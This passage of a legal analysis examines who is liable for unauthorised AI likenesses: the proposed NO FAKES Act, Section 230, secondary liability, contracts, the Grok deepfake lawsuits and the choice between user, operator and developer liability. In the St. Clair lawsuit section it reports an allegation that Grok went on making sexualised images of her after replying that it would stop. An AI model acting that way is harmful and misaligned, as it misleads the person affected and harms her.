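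The app with a menu of 50 unlicensed celebrity voices fits the first description because its operator chose the celebrities, and so does a downloadable add-on that clones one singer. A general voice-cloning service does not fit, because it is not designed to clone any particular person.

The bill deals badly with apps that undress people in photographs. Almost everything such an app produces is unauthorised, but the app works on anyone whose picture is uploaded. A victim could argue that the user specifically identifies her by uploading her photograph. The operator could reply that the app isn't designed to target any specific person, which is the better reading because the bill's wording describes what the product is designed to do before any customer has used it. Tennessee's tool clause, which refers to a "particular, identifiable individual", leaves slightly more room for the victim's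 argument.

Marketing could make a company liable for an otherwise lawful generator. If a music company's adverts promised songs in Jason Isbell's voice without his permission, the third description would probably apply, however many other songs its customers made. A promise to imitate "any singer" might not name anyone specifically enough.

### What a defendant has to know

A hosting platform would be liable only after it received a formal notice or a court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Other defendants would be liable only if they actually knew that the replica or tool was unauthorised, or deliberately avoided finding out. The user who made the drink advert would meet this test because they knew from the start. Someone who reposted the advert believing it was genuine would not be liable, provided they took it down promptly on learning the truth.

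The committee added a defence for publishers of a replica whose resemblance to a real person is "purely coincidental", but it applies only if that person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. A person unknown to the public could not sue over a stock narrator who happened to sound like them, but a well-known radio presenter might be able to.

That distinction is hard to defend on the dignity view of the right, since an accidental resemblance wrongs the presenter no more than it wrongs the neighbour. It may matter less than it seems, because the presenter must still prove that the company knew. A company that had never heard of the presenter wouldn't know about the resemblance until someone pointed it out, and it could then withdraw the voice. If it refused, the presenter would have a stronger case.

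### Exceptions for news, biography and satire

Publishing a replica without consent would remain lawful in these cases:

- **News, public affairs and sport**, if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it.
- **Documentary, historical and biographical works** that show the person as themselves, even with some fictionalisation, unless they give the false impression that the person took part.
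- **Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody**, if the use is "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest.
- **Fleeting or negligible uses.**
- **Adverts for works in these categories**, if the replica is relevant to the work.

None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence under the bill, although it might keep a replica outside Montana's law.

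The video mocking a politician should qualify as satire. A drama about Olivia de Havilland's life could use her replica without permission, as long as viewers did not think she had taken part. A thriller that cast the replica as a detective would need permission. The bill makes roughly the same distinction as California's AB 1836, between portraying someone and using their replica as a performer.

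Some harmless uses fit none of the exceptions. A fan might post a realistic video in which the singer wishes a friend a happy birthday. The video isn't news, biography or satire, and it isn't fleeting if the singer is on screen throughout. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, objects that the exceptions leave out several kinds of lawful speech, and the birthday video seems to be an example.

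### Notice and takedown

The bill classifies itself as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, which would take away a platform's usual immunity for its users' posts. In exchange, it offers a safe harbour to platforms that follow a removal procedure:

1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a written notice. It must identify the replica and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies.
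2. The platform removes the replica as soon as is feasible and tells both sides. A site built around users' uploads must also take down later copies that match the file's digital fingerprint, a code computed from its contents.
3. The uploader may send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake.
4. The platform may restore the video after at least 14 days, unless the complainant has gone to court.

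Platforms have no general duty to search for replicas. A digital fingerprint identifies one specific file, so a singer whose replica appears in an advert might have to send a new notice if someone cropped the advert and reposted it.

The procedure demands much more of uploaders than of complainants. A complainant can sign a notice electronically, but an uploader must sign a counter-notice by hand, in person before a notary, and include their address and telephone number. The platform passes all of this to the complainant. The uploader must also agree to be sued in federal court. An anonymous satirist who wanted a video restored would have to reveal their identity to the politician they had mocked, and the platform could still refuse to restore it.

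The bill would let complainants identify anonymous posters. If a complainant submitted a copy of the takedown notice and a sworn declaration, a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena ordering the platform to name the uploader, without a judge first reviewing the merits of the claim. This would spare complainants one of the main expenses of suing over a replica, but it would also expose people whose posts were lawful.

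Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice owes $25,000 or the victim's losses and legal costs, whichever is higher. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A politician whose staff sent ten careless notices against satirical videos would risk $250,000. Uploaders face the same penalty for a false counter-notice, which may discourage a satirist who is unsure what "bona fide" means.

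### Damages for one posted video

A successful plaintiff could choose between a fixed award and their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. If the user posts the drink advert on a social network, the fixed awards would be:

| Defendant | Fixed award to the singer |
|---|---|
| The user, acting as a private individual | $5,000 |
| The drink company, if it posted the advert itself | $25,000 |
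| The social network, if it removes the video promptly after a valid notice | Nothing |
| The social network, if it has made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure but wrongly leaves this video up | $25,000 |
| The social network, if it has made no such effort | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |
| Companies A and B, as suppliers of general tools | Nothing |

A platform in the worst category would owe $200,000 after 40 displays and reach the cap after 150. The bill doesn't settle whether every view counts as a display. If it does, a popular video could reach the cap within seconds. The bill also doesn't expressly exclude views from before the notice, but the better reading is that only later views count, because a platform is not liable until a notice arrives. For a video with 15 million views after the notice, the cap works out to five cents a view.

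The fixed awards matter most to people who cannot prove a loss. A singer who usually charges $200,000 for an endorsement would claim that sum instead of the fixed award. The neighbour would receive $5,000 from the user, compared with California's minimum of $750, and the court would also have to order a losing defendant to pay the neighbour's reasonable legal fees. A winning defendant would recover fees only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. The neighbour could collect the money only if the user were able to pay.

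The awards for forbidden tools are less well designed. A company that sells the app with 50 celebrity voices would owe $25,000 for the product. If each celebrity can collect that sum separately, which the wording seems to allow, the total would be $1.25 million. A platform that hosts such a tool and makes no good-faith effort to follow the procedure would owe $750,000 for it. But a site whose primary function is to distribute forbidden tools doesn't count as an online service under the bill, so it loses the safe harbour but its fixed award drops to $25,000 per tool.

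### State claims that would survive

The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas only "in an expressive work", a term it does not define. That is much less than the single national rule that *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (Hollabaugh, 2026), a music trade report, lists among the benefits supporters expect. The drink advert is probably not an expressive work, so the singer could bring both state and federal claims.

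Even for expressive works, the bill preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025. California's judge-made claim from *Midler* would survive, as would Tennessee's ELVIS Act, including its tool clause. States could also keep passing laws on sexual and election-related replicas. The bill would mainly preempt newer laws, such as those of Montana and Washington and New York's 2025 amendment, to the extent that they create claims over replicas in films, songs and similar works.

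An AI service would therefore still need to study Tennessee's law before offering cloned voices. The bill's exemption for general-purpose tools would not change this, because it blocks only claims under the bill itself. Musicians could keep suing Suno under older state laws after the bill passed.

### Supporters and critics

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the RIAA, which represents record companies, support the bill. The RIAA calls it a "measured, vetted approach" that would reduce costly litigation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI and TikTok also endorse it. The bill would free OpenAI from liability for general tools and give TikTok a safe harbour for users' posts, which helps explain their support. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026) names other supporters, including the American Medical Association, Getty Images and RAINN, an organisation that works against sexual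 violence.

Opposition comes mainly from civil liberties groups. In a June letter, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology and others urged the committee to oppose the bill as written. CyberScoop describes their fear of a "heckler's veto", in which public figures flood platforms with complaints about material they dislike and the platforms remove it to be safe. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed the letter, Mullin (2026) makes the same argument in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*.

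Blackburn replied that the sponsors had "excluded commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody content from being removed". That overstates the exceptions, which protect a platform from liability for leaving a satire up but don't stop it from taking the satire down. The penalty for false notices is a better answer, since it would deter the most blatant abuse.

It would not change the platform's calculation. Suppose the politician sends a notice about the satirical video and the platform is unsure whether the exception applies. Removing the video costs the platform nothing, while leaving it up risks $25,000 and the politician's legal fees if a court later finds that the exception does not apply. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a replica at all would owe only actual damages, but the bill gives no such relief to one that reasonably believes a replica is satire. The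 EFF complains that the bill does not protect a platform's judgement on difficult questions, and it is right about satire. Extending the reasonable-belief rule to the exceptions would meet much of the objection with little loss of protection for the singer or the neighbour.

The free speech organisation FIRE makes a more basic criticism, that the right is too broad. It argues that the bill turns a narrow protection into a general property right, although the law can already punish AI-generated fraud and defamation. Existing law does leave gaps. The drink advert does not defraud the neighbour, and appearing to recommend a drink may not damage their reputation. But a federal law limited to adverts and to replicas that replace a performer's work would fill that gap without covering the birthday video.

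The bill's breadth could also make it vulnerable in court. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act*, written in April 2025 about an earlier version, argued that the right restricts speech based on its content and must therefore survive strict scrutiny. It objected that every use of a replica would need permission unless it fell within a closed list of uncertain exceptions. The 2026 text keeps that structure and applies even when a replica neither deceives anyone nor takes work from a performer, so it is harder to defend as a narrow remedy for either harm. Courts could still uphold it as applied to fake endorsements.

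### Progress in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt supported advancing it but wanted stronger free speech protections before the full Senate considered it. Democrat Alex Padilla asked for changes to the duties of music services, video game developers and other platforms.

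By then the bill had become part of a larger negotiation. The Trump administration was offering to back NO FAKES and child-safety legislation if Congress also blocked state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, states that Cruz told the president the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

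On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass NO FAKES on its own by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the formal vote but lets any one senator block a bill. Cruz objected, citing the risk to satirical sites such as The Onion and to AI videos like those President Trump posts, but offered to keep working on the text. Coons answered that NO FAKES was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

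The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, which takes more time but does not need every senator's agreement. The House, which has its own version, H.R. 8915, would also have to pass the bill. If the two chambers do not finish before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

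## Who can be sued today

NO FAKES is still a bill, so the singer in the drink advert has to rely mainly on state law. The possible defendants are the user who made and posted the video, the social network that showed it, company B, whose app generated it, and company A, which trained the model. The claim against the user is the strongest, but it may be worth the least because the user is less likely than the companies to be able to pay. The companies, however, have defences that the user lacks.

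### The user who posts the advert

The user is directly liable because they chose the singer, asked for an endorsement and published the result to sell a drink. Using software to produce it is not a defense. Ford's advertising agency had to pay Bette Midler even though someone else sang in the ad.

Section 230, a federal statute, shields any "provider or user" of an online service from liability for other people's material. It does not protect the person who made the advert, but it may protect someone who reposts it unchanged.

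To identify an anonymous user, the singer can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records from the social network, which may have only an email address and the IP address from which the user logged in. A second demand, to the internet provider, may produce a subscriber's name. Courts often require some evidence that the claim is valid before they let a plaintiff identify an anonymous speaker, and the provider may have deleted its logs by then.

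Finding the user does not guarantee payment. If the singer wins $200,000, their usual endorsement fee, but the user has only $3,000 in savings, the singer cannot collect most of the award unless the user's finances improve. A court order to take the video down may be more useful, but it will not remove copies that strangers have already made.

### Section 230 in three steps

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to promote free expression online and to spare platforms the burden of policing vast amounts of other people's material, as Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains. A company can use the defence if it meets three conditions:

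1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers websites, apps and social networks.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information in dispute.
3. "Another information content provider" supplied that information.

The social network meets all three conditions when it shows the user's post. It keeps the Section 230 defence even if the singer complains, because that defence, unlike the one under copyright's notice-and-takedown rules, does not depend on removing the post.

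In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. This makes the defence less valuable in practice, because a platform that would eventually win may now have to spend more on lawyers first. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a page of posts on the technology site Techdirt, criticises the ruling, arguing that the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible.

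### The intellectual property exception

Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". If the right of publicity is such a law, Section 230 does not protect the social network from the singer's claim. Goodyear identifies two conflicting federal appeals court decisions on this question.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued two companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites with allegedly stolen pictures. One claim relied on California's right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit held that "intellectual property" in Section 230 means only federal intellectual property. The court reasoned that state laws differ widely, and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat Congress's aim of protecting the internet from conflicting state rules.

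In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, sued after a shop security camera's photo of her appeared in a Facebook advert for a dating service. The Third Circuit ruled 2–1 that Section 230 did not block her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. Section 230 has an exception for "any law" pertaining to intellectual property, and the majority read this to include state law because Congress had referred specifically to federal or state law elsewhere in the section. It considered the Pennsylvania statute an intellectual property law because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity, much as trademark law protects the value of a brand.

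*Hepp* seems the better reading of the text, though the Ninth Circuit's practical concern is reasonable given how much the states' publicity laws differ. For now, the result depends on where the case is heard. A federal court in California must follow *CCBill*, one in Pennsylvania or New Jersey must follow *Hepp*, and most others may follow either. But plaintiffs cannot sue every company in Pennsylvania. Hepp also sued Reddit and Imgur, and the courts dismissed those claims because the companies' conduct was not sufficiently connected to the state.

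Whether a platform can be sued also depends on the wording of state law. New York's sections 50 and 51 are part of a privacy statute. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a federal judge in New York held that a model's claim under those sections was not an intellectual property claim, so Section 230 protected the online retailers she had sued. When a state describes the claim as protecting dignity or privacy, a platform can more easily argue that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims does not apply. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to restore dignity as the basis of the right.

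Even without Section 230 immunity, the social network would not automatically be liable, because the singer would still have to show that the network itself used their identity. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a California appeals court rejected a musician's publicity claim over pages that criticised him. Facebook had earned money from adverts beside those pages, but the adverts did not use his name or picture. NO FAKES would be classified as an intellectual property law, which would settle the disagreement between *CCBill* and *Hepp* for its own federal claim.

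### Who provides a generated image

Company B's app made the video, so the company can use Section 230 as a defense only if the video still counts as information that someone else provided.

The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains why this definition is hard to apply when a language model invents a claim about a public figure. The user prompted the answer but did not write it, the developer built the model but did not choose the answer, and the model is not a legal person.

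Company B's best argument is that the user supplied everything unlawful about the advert. Under a test the Ninth Circuit adopted in 2008, a website becomes responsible for developing its users' content only if it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful. The user chose the singer, the drink and the endorsement, and the app would have drawn an invented face just as readily.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, defends extending Section 230 to generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for recommending terrorist material through an algorithm that treated all content alike. The comparison is weak because *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute and did not decide what Section 230 covers, and because Twitter was recommending other people's posts.

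The singer can reply that being responsible "in part" is enough. The app produced the face, the voice and every frame of the video from a sentence the user typed. The likeness makes the video unlawful, so B's contribution was not incidental. B also does not need protection from the burden that concerned Congress in 1996, because it is not sorting through large numbers of other people's posts.

An older publicity case, *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), supports the singer. Facebook had turned its users' clicks on "Like" buttons into adverts that showed their names and profile pictures to their friends. A federal judge in California let the users' claim under section 3344 proceed. The users had supplied all the raw material, but Facebook had allegedly helped create the adverts by turning that material into something new.

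*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings about investment scams that bear more directly on generative AI. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that adverts on Facebook and Instagram had lured them into buying Chinese penny stocks, and that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the adverts' text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from these allegations. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the wording, but it was "still the creation of Meta".

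On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread such adverts. He said the core wrong was the scammers' choice to use the plaintiffs' likenesses in false endorsements. Meta had given the scammers a way to distribute adverts but had not helped write them.

By this reasoning, company B resembles Meta in *Bouck* because it generated the advert, and the social network resembles Meta in *Suddeth* because it only showed the advert. But *Bouck* is an early ruling by a trial judge who had to assume that the allegations were true. Seeborg dismissed the case in June because a federal securities statute barred the claims. The argument that Meta helped to make the false statements had defeated Meta's Section 230 defence, but it also brought the claims within that statute.

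Defamation cases may produce the next rulings. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. Such cases are harder for an AI company to defend than the drink advert, because a person who asks a chatbot about Starbuck has not asked for false statements, whereas company B's user asked for the likeness that the singer complains about.

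The singer nevertheless seems to have the better argument when a user types only a name, because company B's system supplied the face. B's argument is stronger when a user uploads the neighbour's photograph and asks for a small change. If a court decides that B did help to create the video, the disagreement between *CCBill* and *Hepp* no longer matters to B, because B would have no immunity whatever the exception covers.

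### When supplying a tool is enough

Company A never saw the user's request. The singer could argue that A used their identity in training, which is an untested theory, or that A is responsible for helping the user. The second argument depends on secondary liability, which under general American tort law requires proof of three things:

1. The user violated the singer's right.
2. Company A knew that the user's conduct was wrongful.
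3. Company A substantially assisted or encouraged it.

The second requirement usually protects a developer. Company A knows that some people will misuse its model, but it does not know about this advert. Its defence would be weaker if the singer's lawyer had sent it proof that one of its business customers was producing fake endorsements every day, and A had kept selling that customer access. Such a warning would matter less in a case against the developer of an open-weight speech model, because that developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

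Courts have rarely applied these principles to publicity claims, and two cases brought by Perfect 10 had different outcomes. In 2002 a federal judge in Los Angeles thought the company would probably succeed against Cybernet, an age-checking service, for aiding publicity violations by pornographic websites. Cybernet shared the websites' revenue and reviewed their content. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim against credit card companies that processed payments, and doubted whether California law recognised such liability. A developer that only sells access to a general model looks more like Visa, while one that helps a customer design a celebrity voice app looks more like Cybernet.

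Whether a supplier encouraged misuse of its tool can matter more than whether it knew about the misuse. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting that infringement. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer whose adverts invite customers to clone famous singers. Illinois and Tennessee have their own rules for suppliers, so plaintiffs there do not depend on these precedents.

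It is also unclear what a company knows when only its software has processed the request. Meta argued in *Bouck* that nobody at the company had noticed the suspicious adverts because an automated system had reviewed them. Seeborg rejected this argument because Meta had chosen to automate the review. Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine "knows" something. The answer could decide a case against company B. If its filter flags the singer's name and the app makes the video anyway, the singer will argue that B had knowledge, and B will reply that a flag is only a statistical guess.

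### Contracts that move the cost

Contracts between A, B and the user can decide who finally pays, but they do not stop the singer from suing any of the three, because the singer never signed the contracts. In the Tom Waits case, the advertising agency had promised to cover Frito-Lay's liability, but Waits sued both companies.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from legal claims. Company A's terms might require company B to indemnify it for claims arising from B's app, and B's terms might require the same of each user. If a singer won $200,000 from A, A could recover that sum from B, and B could then demand it from the user. If the user had only $3,000, B would bear the other $197,000. Indemnities therefore tend to leave the cost with the last party in the chain that can pay it, here company B.

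An indemnity can also protect the customer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products' output, provided they used its built-in filters. Company B should check whether any indemnity from A covers publicity claims, since one limited to copyright would not cover the singer's claim.

The person depicted usually cannot enforce a company's rules for its users. The *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that Meta had broken its own terms by allowing scam adverts. Seeborg disagreed, because the terms imposed duties on users and did not promise any particular action by Meta. If company B's terms ban fake endorsements, B can close the user's account, but the singer probably cannot sue B for failing to do so.

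Terms bind users only if they agreed to them. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case, xAI sought to move the lawsuit to Texas under the terms of its chatbot, Grok. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused in August 2026 because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen had given the user conspicuous enough notice of the terms to form a contract. The ruling concerned where to hold the case, but an indemnity in the same terms would face the same objection.

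### The lawsuits over Grok

The lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images may provide the first detailed answers to several of these questions. xAI trained the model and ran the app, and Grok had its own account on the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, but it is still called xAI in the court cases.

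*Doe v. X.AI* began in a federal court in California on 23 January 2026. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), anyone on X could tag Grok beneath another person's photograph and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok would post the result publicly. The first plaintiff alleges that Grok altered a fully clothed photograph of her to show her in a revealing bikini, and that the picture stayed online for three days. If that is right, xAI's system both made and published the image. Lawfare raises a similar question about Grok's replies to users who ask whether a post is true, since the same service distributes the post and adds its own material.

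Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports two likeness claims against xAI: appropriation and a violation of California's publicity statute. The plaintiffs also allege defects in Grok's design and manufacture, negligence, public nuisance, unfair competition, defamation, intrusion into private affairs and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

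The likeness claims will probably depend on whether the images were put to commercial use. The plaintiffs allege that the ability to make such images increased demand for subscriptions, which cost between $8 and $300 a month, and that xAI advertised a "spicy" mode as a benefit of paying. But Grok altered the first plaintiff's photograph between 24 December and 8 January, when X users could make a limited number of images without paying. The complaint calls this period a kind of free trial. A court might accept that, since giving away samples is an ordinary way to sell a product, but a free trial ties the image to sales less directly than a fee for the image itself would.

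The product claims avoid that difficulty because they do not require commercial use of anyone's identity. According to Baldocchi's law review commentary *Defective by Design*, a plaintiff claiming a design defect must usually show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial cause of the injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. According to the complaint, competitors filtered their training data, tested their models for misuse and checked both requests and finished images, while xAI did not do so adequately. The complaint also quotes alleged instructions to Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise.

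Courts developed product liability for physical goods that cause physical injuries, so xAI can argue that it doesn't apply because Grok is a service and the plaintiffs' injuries are emotional. But in the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

The court in *Doe* has so far decided only procedural questions. The case now has four plaintiffs, all using pseudonyms. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wanted to move the case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who used X had clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms, which require lawsuits to be brought in northern Texas. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which one. The fourth plaintiff,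 who is not alleged to have used X, says a relative used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

In September 2026 the judge refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling keeps the case in the Ninth Circuit but does not find that xAI did anything unlawful. In that circuit, *CCBill* prevents the publicity claims from using Section 230's intellectual property exception. If xAI raises Section 230, those claims will therefore depend on whether Grok's pictures count as information from somebody else.

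Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York eight days before the *Doe* complaint. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her, including some that showed her as a child, and continued after responding that it would stop. She too claims that Grok is a defective product. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken X's terms by suing elsewhere. She replied that the terms should not apply because her complaint is about images of her, not her own use of X, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex*.

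She has had less procedural success than the *Doe* plaintiffs. In January a federal judge in New York denied her an emergency temporary restraining order, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By July her case was due to move to Texas. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the judge refused to delay the move while she asked the Second Circuit to intervene. Similar complaints about Grok could therefore go before different appeals courts, and neither the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, nor its trial courts have to follow *CCBill*.

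xAI has also sued people who used Grok. In July 2026 it brought a claim in a federal court in Texas against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, a Reuters report, states that xAI accuses him of breaking its terms by uploading ordinary photographs and trying to turn them into sexual images of adults and children. It wants damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok. These are allegations, and the criminal charges do not prove them.

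xAI has sued a user over output from its own system, apparently the first such lawsuit by an AI company, according to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). xAI sued an Arkansas photographer on a similar basis in August, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

Even if xAI wins these cases, it could still be liable to the people in the pictures, who never signed the contracts that its users broke. In its complaint against the South Carolina man, xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the national centre that handles suspected child abuse material. xAI offers these numbers as evidence that it enforces its rules, but a plaintiff suing xAI could cite them to show that it knew how often people misused Grok.

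A state can also act against the supplier directly. Minnesota passed a law, separate from its election deepfake statute, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation for services that let users "nudify" pictures of people. xAI challenged it under the First Amendment. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued, leaving the free speech question for later, as Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), but did not rule it unconstitutional.

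### The position of each party

For the drink advert and the cloned voice, the current position is roughly as follows:

| Party | Most likely claim | Main defence | Present uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who posts the advert | Direct publicity claim | None that is strong for an advert made without consent | Whether the singer can identify the user and collect any money |
| Social network | Publicity claim for showing the post | Section 230, or that it did not itself use the singer's identity | Whether courts outside the Ninth and Third Circuits will follow *CCBill* or *Hepp* |
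| Company B, the app operator | Direct publicity claim for generating the video, or a defective design claim | The user supplied what was unlawful, so Section 230 applies | Whether a generated video is information from somebody else |
| Company A, the model developer | Secondary liability for helping the user | It did not know about the advert | Whether the state recognises secondary liability for publicity violations, and how specific the knowledge must be |
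| Developer of the open-weight voice model | Secondary liability, or a claim under a state's tool clause | The model has many lawful uses, and the developer had no control over this one | Whether promoting voice cloning, or ignoring warnings before release, would be enough |

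## Whether users, app operators or model developers should be liable

Much of this uncertainty comes from courts applying rules written for advertisers and websites. A legislature could settle it by deciding whether the user, the app operator, the model developer or more than one of them should be liable for an unauthorised AI likeness. Hosting platforms raise a different problem because they become involved only after the likeness exists.

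Five criteria help to compare the choices:

1. Knowledge: who knows what the likeness is for.
2. Prevention: who can stop the harm at the lowest cost.
3. Profit: who earns money from the activity.
4. Ability to pay: who can compensate the person depicted.
5. Lawful expression: how much harmless or protected material would disappear if this party were liable.

The criteria reflect different ideas about the purpose of liability. Knowledge matters most to those who think the law should hold people responsible for their choices. Economists tend to care more about prevention, and they call the party who can avoid a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Ability to pay is a weak reason for liability on its own, because a bystander who had no part in the harm may also be able to pay.

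### Suing only the user

The argument for making only the user liable has four premises:

1. The user chooses whom to depict and what the result is for.
2. Someone who makes both choices is responsible for the result.
3. Victims can find users and collect damages from them.
4. Making companies liable as well would suppress lawful uses and prevent little extra harm.

The first premise fits the user who types the singer's name and asks for a drink advert, but not Lovo's customers, who could not know whose voice they were choosing. The second premise is hard to deny, but it does not rule out shared responsibility, because two people can both be at fault for the same injury.

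The third premise is the weakest. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that most people who make harmful deepfakes are impossible to identify, out of reach or too poor to pay. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

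Even if victims can identify the user, he may not have enough money to compensate them. The same brief describes three women who told Minnesota legislators about sexual images that a trusted friend had made of them. One said that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. If he had $40,000 and 80 victims won their cases, an equal split would give each of them $500.

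Users who put someone's likeness in an advert are easier to trace, because a seller has to tell customers where to buy the product. User liability therefore works best for the commercial cases that the right of publicity originally covered, and worst for anonymous abuse.

The fourth premise is partly true. If only users are liable, company B has no legal reason to block a satirist's request in case someone else makes an unlawful advert. But for some kinds of material, a company can prevent much harm without blocking much lawful expression. Minnesota points out in its brief that xAI admits it can switch off Grok's ability to undress people without switching off the rest of its image editor.

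### Making the app operator liable

Supporters of operator liability can argue as follows:

1. The operator receives every request and upload, and can examine the result before the user sees it.
2. It can therefore check for consent or block a request more cheaply than anyone else can prevent the harm.
3. It earns money from the service and can usually compensate victims or buy insurance.
4. Its checks can separate harmful requests from lawful ones well enough.

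The first premise holds for company B, but B does not see what users do with a video after making it. A video in which the singer praises a drink might be an advert, a comedy sketch or a proposal that the drink company plans to send to the singer's manager. A user can also make an innocent video and add a false endorsement elsewhere.

How easily an operator can check for consent depends on the product. A voice app can ask a customer to read out a random sentence and compare it with the uploaded recording, which is a reasonable test of whether people are cloning their own voices. A similar test would not work for the neighbour, who is not present when the user uploads the photograph. B could ask the user to confirm that the neighbour agreed, but a dishonest user would say yes. Asking still has some value, because a false answer would be evidence against the user. According to material cited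 in Minnesota's brief, fewer than half of the "nudify" apps in one study asked for such confirmation.

Operators also differ greatly in what they can pay. According to the brief, SpaceX, xAI's owner, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok and other claims. Collecting damages from a small undressing app run from abroad may be no easier than collecting them from its users.

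The fourth premise depends on what the law requires of the operator. Strict liability would make B pay for every harmful replica that got through its filter, even if B was not at fault. Under a negligence rule, B would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. Negligence is the better rule for the drink advert, because even a careful operator will sometimes mistake an advert for a sketch. It also gives B less reason to block every famous name.

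### Treating the developer as a manufacturer

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose to treat AI companies like the makers of other dangerous products. They write about sexual deepfakes, and by "manufacturers" they mean both the companies that develop generative AI and those that deploy it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A manufacturer must include affordable protections for people whom its product could foreseeably harm.
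2. Generative AI tools are products, and people foreseeably use them to make sexual deepfakes.
3. Companies can afford safeguards that would prevent many of these images or identify the people who made them.
4. Victims have no good alternative, because users are hard to sue and Section 230 protects platforms.
5. Companies that leave out the safeguards should therefore compensate the victims.

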